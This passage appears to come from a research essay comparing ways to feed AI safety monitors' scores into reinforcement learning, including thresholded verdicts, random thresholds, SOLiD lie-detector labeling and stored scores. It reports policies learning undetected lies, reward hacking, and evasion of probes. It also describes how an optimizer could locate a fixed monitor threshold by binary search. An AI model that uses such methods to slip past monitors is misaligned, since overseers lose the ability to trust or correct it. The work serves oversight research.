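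They then had the model state its confidence p and averaged the reward over all thresholds instead of drawing one at random. With rewards rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, this average is 2pv − p², where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. This version worked much better, though perhaps not only because it removed the noise from the random draws. The model also had a different task, and the original penalty could be huge (99 points at t = 0.99).

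Random thresholds reduce crowding if their range is wide enough. In the severity model, the agent gains 6x − x²/2 from an act of severity x. With a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 6 and a penalty of 18, the expected penalty is 3x, so the agent chooses x = 3, as it did under the graded penalty. With a threshold drawn between 1.5 and 2.5 and a penalty of 12, the agent chooses x = 1.5, so the narrow range only moves the crowding to its lower end.

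*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* gives a simple case where randomness makes gaming pointless. Half of the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a value of 1. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by faking a 2. If the rule accepts only 2s, all the unqualified applicants fake it, and the rule classifies only half of the group correctly. If the rule accepts every 2 and a random half of the 1s, faking raises an applicant's expected gain by 0.5 but also loses them 0.5, so nobody does it. The rule is then right 75% of the time, but this requires accepting half of the unqualified applicants. A safety monitor that passes harmful outputs at random would be hard to justify in deployment, though it might be acceptable in training.

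A monitor with a random threshold must draw it again for each output. If the threshold stays fixed, an optimizer that can query it repeatedly and control the scores of its outputs can locate it to within a hundredth of the scale in seven steps of binary search. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022), the designer publishes a family of fixed classifiers and then picks one at random. This single draw can deter people who have to act before they know which classifier applies.

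Repeated verdicts reveal the score even if the threshold is redrawn each time. Among the ten made-up programming answers, answer 5 (a cheat) scored 0.35 and answer 6 (honest) scored 0.41. If a uniform random threshold is drawn separately for each verdict, it takes about 520 verdicts on each answer to distinguish them at two standard errors. If both answers share each draw, it takes only about 63, because the verdicts differ only when the threshold falls between the two scores. Applying one random threshold to a whole GRPO group would therefore speed up learning of both good behavior and the monitor's errors. An attacker with a few dozen tries would learn much less from verdicts at random thresholds than from scores.

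Judges whose grades vary between readings already supply some randomness of this kind. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared whole-number grades from GPT-5.5 with continuous scores that a second model derived from GPT-5.5's reasoning. Averaging 16 readings instead of using one raised accuracy by 4.2 points for the whole-number grades, mostly by breaking ties, and by 1.1 points for the continuous scores. The continuous scores were still 2.1 points more accurate after averaging, so averaging recovered only part of the finer signal.

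### A detector that only directs labelers

A developer can also keep a monitor out of the reinforcement learning reward and use it earlier, when labeling data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies one such method, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors).

1. Train a probe to detect lies, using a small set of answers with reliable labels.
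2. Run the probe on pairs of answers, and flag every answer whose score is above a threshold.
3. Send flagged answers to expensive labelers who recognize lies, and the rest to cheap labelers who don't.
4. Train a reward model on the resulting preferences.
5. Train the policy against the reward model. The probe takes no part in this step.

SOLiD never directly rewards a lower probe score. Neither does screening, which prevented representation drift when used with probes but did not prevent semantic evasion. But Cundy and Gleave point out that SOLiD doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the policy that earns the most reward still tells lies that the detector misses and the cheap labelers like.

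In their experiments, simulated labelers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. If the detector catches 70% of lies, labelers prefer the lie in 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 30%, of comparisons. A reward model that couldn't distinguish undetected lies from detected ones would therefore score truthful answers higher on average. Yet policies trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The reward models must have learned to recognize the lies the detector misses.

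Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, calculated how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. Reward models that did so more often produced final policies that told more undetected lies, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.94 depending on the base model. Detectors that caught more lies weakened the reward models' preference for undetected lies because they left fewer of them in the data. Out of 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 70% leaves 18,000 as examples of rewarded lying, while one that catches 99% leaves 600.

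Cundy and Gleave trained a second, more accurate reward model to predict the exact reward of each answer, and it generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. Weak KL penalties also led to more lying. With a very weak penalty, the policy's answers all followed a template that opened with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". Direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of trying out new answers, held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

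Hollinsworth and colleagues tested SOLiD on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained policy's answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. For these measurements, a lie counted as undetected if its score was below 0.999, whatever threshold training had used. The downward trend was clear for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, but they ran few experiments on the largest model.

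Despite the improvement, larger reward models favored undetected lies more strongly when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, and there was no clear trend with better detectors. Part of the improvement arose because larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began and a tight KL limit kept the policy close to that starting point. Developers may not want such a tight limit in long training runs.

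For models above 1 billion parameters, the detector caught 90% of lies while flagging under 3% of truthful answers, when tested on the kind of data it had learned from. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on a different set of questions, the Qwen detectors flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at the same detection rate. In another test, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers. Lies remained about as rare in most of these tests, but the expensive labelers would have to review so many truthful answers that the method would save little.

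A variant called SOLiD-Defer avoids this expense by rejecting flagged answers without review. In the simulation, a flagged truthful answer gets the same low reward as a flagged lie. If its paired lie passes the detector, the lie is preferred 95% of the time, so false alarms can train the reward model to prefer lies. Even so, SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the original method with detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, with an undetected-lie rate of 10–20%. It also held up in a test where about half of truthful answers triggered false alarms. Most lies in that test were also flagged, and a pair with two flagged answers produces no preference.

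### Recording more than training receives

A developer can return a verdict to the training process while storing the full score for people to examine. A graded penalty rewards lowering the score all the way to zero, while a verdict rewards only getting below the threshold. Bad outputs may therefore collect just below the threshold, with scores still well above those of good outputs. This clustering is a problem for behavior, but it would also be visible in the stored scores and serve as a warning, much like the bunching of incomes below a tax notch.

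The best evidence comes from Cundy and Gleave, who trained a policy with GRPO using a SOLiD detector that caught only 57% of lies. The trained policy lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of these lies scored below the threshold used in training, so a log of verdicts would have shown very few of them. But many scored much higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold could still have caught them, though with more false alarms.

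A raised score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove lying. Another policy, trained with direct preference optimization, also had raised scores, although 85% of its answers were truthful. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the full score, so it doesn't show that withholding the score kept the lies detectable.

The recorded score also depends on whether the probe reads the activations of the original model or of the model being trained. Cundy and Gleave ran their probe on the original model's activations, which training can't change. When Wong and colleagues penalized models with a thresholded probe that read their current activations, representation drift lowered the probe's scores by 0.24 on average, so a record of those scores would have become misleading. Running the original model on the same text avoids this problem but takes more compute.

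Storing both scores also lets an overseer measure representation drift during training. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on hacks from three earlier runs and used it to penalize hacks in seven new ones. This suppressed hacking, but the probe scored the trained models' activations 0.32 lower on average than the original model's for the same text. This gap showed that the models were learning to evade the probe, which an overseer looking only at hacking rates and flags would have missed.

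Cundy and Gleave recommend a second monitor, never used in training, as an additional check. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses one judge for the training reward and three other monitors to evaluate the result. Zhou and Tao likewise included a judge that read the model's reasoning and code without affecting its reward.

The second monitor should be a different kind of monitor from the first. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the judges not used in training also lost much of their accuracy, but they were all language models with the same prompt as the training judge. A probe or a set of hidden tests would probably share fewer of that judge's weaknesses, although Wong and colleagues did not measure this.

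A withheld score can still reach the policy through the developer's decisions. If a developer trains 16 versions of a model and keeps the one that the second monitor rates best, the choice passes on up to four bits of information about that monitor. Doing this repeatedly is a slow form of training against the monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* avoids this by using the training judge's reward on held-out questions to choose which version to keep. A developer who needs to consult the second monitor often could limit its answers, as Thresholdout does with a hidden data set.

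None of these studies tests the whole design directly. A direct test would train one set of policies on a monitor's score and another on its verdict, while recording the full score and a second monitor's output for both sets. The two penalties would need to exert similar pressure, and Zhou and Tao warn that equal penalty weights don't ensure this when the scores have different units. Researchers would then compare policies that misbehave equally often, according to reliable outside labels, and measure how many of the bad outputs each recorded score still detects at a fixed false-positive rate.

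### The designs side by side

The table assumes that the overseer keeps whatever the monitor computes, except in the row for a bare verdict.

| Design | Signal for learning | Information given away | Problems at the edge | Visible to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | graded at every level, including the monitor's errors | the score | no sharp line, but heavy penalties also fall on harmless behavior | the full score |
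| Bare verdict | strongest near the threshold, none when a whole group gets the same verdict | at most one bit per output | crowding, and no restraint beyond the line | verdicts only |
| Reward that levels off | strong at first, weak at high scores unless GRPO rescales it | the ranking, and the score itself if the reward is precise | few, unless the curve rises abruptly | the full score |
| Calibrated probability | graded, weaker where calibration fails | the judge's probability, including its errors | no sharp line | a probability that labeled answers can check |
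| Random threshold | same average as a graded penalty, with more noise | one bit at a time, and the score after many repeats | less crowding if the range is wide | the full score |
| SOLiD | indirect, through the reward model | the detector's gaps, as far as the reward model learns them | lies just below the threshold go to labelers who miss them | the detector's score, with many false alarms on unfamiliar data |
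| Recorded score, returned verdict | same as a bare verdict | at most one bit per output, plus what the developer's choices reveal | same as a bare verdict | the full score and a second monitor |
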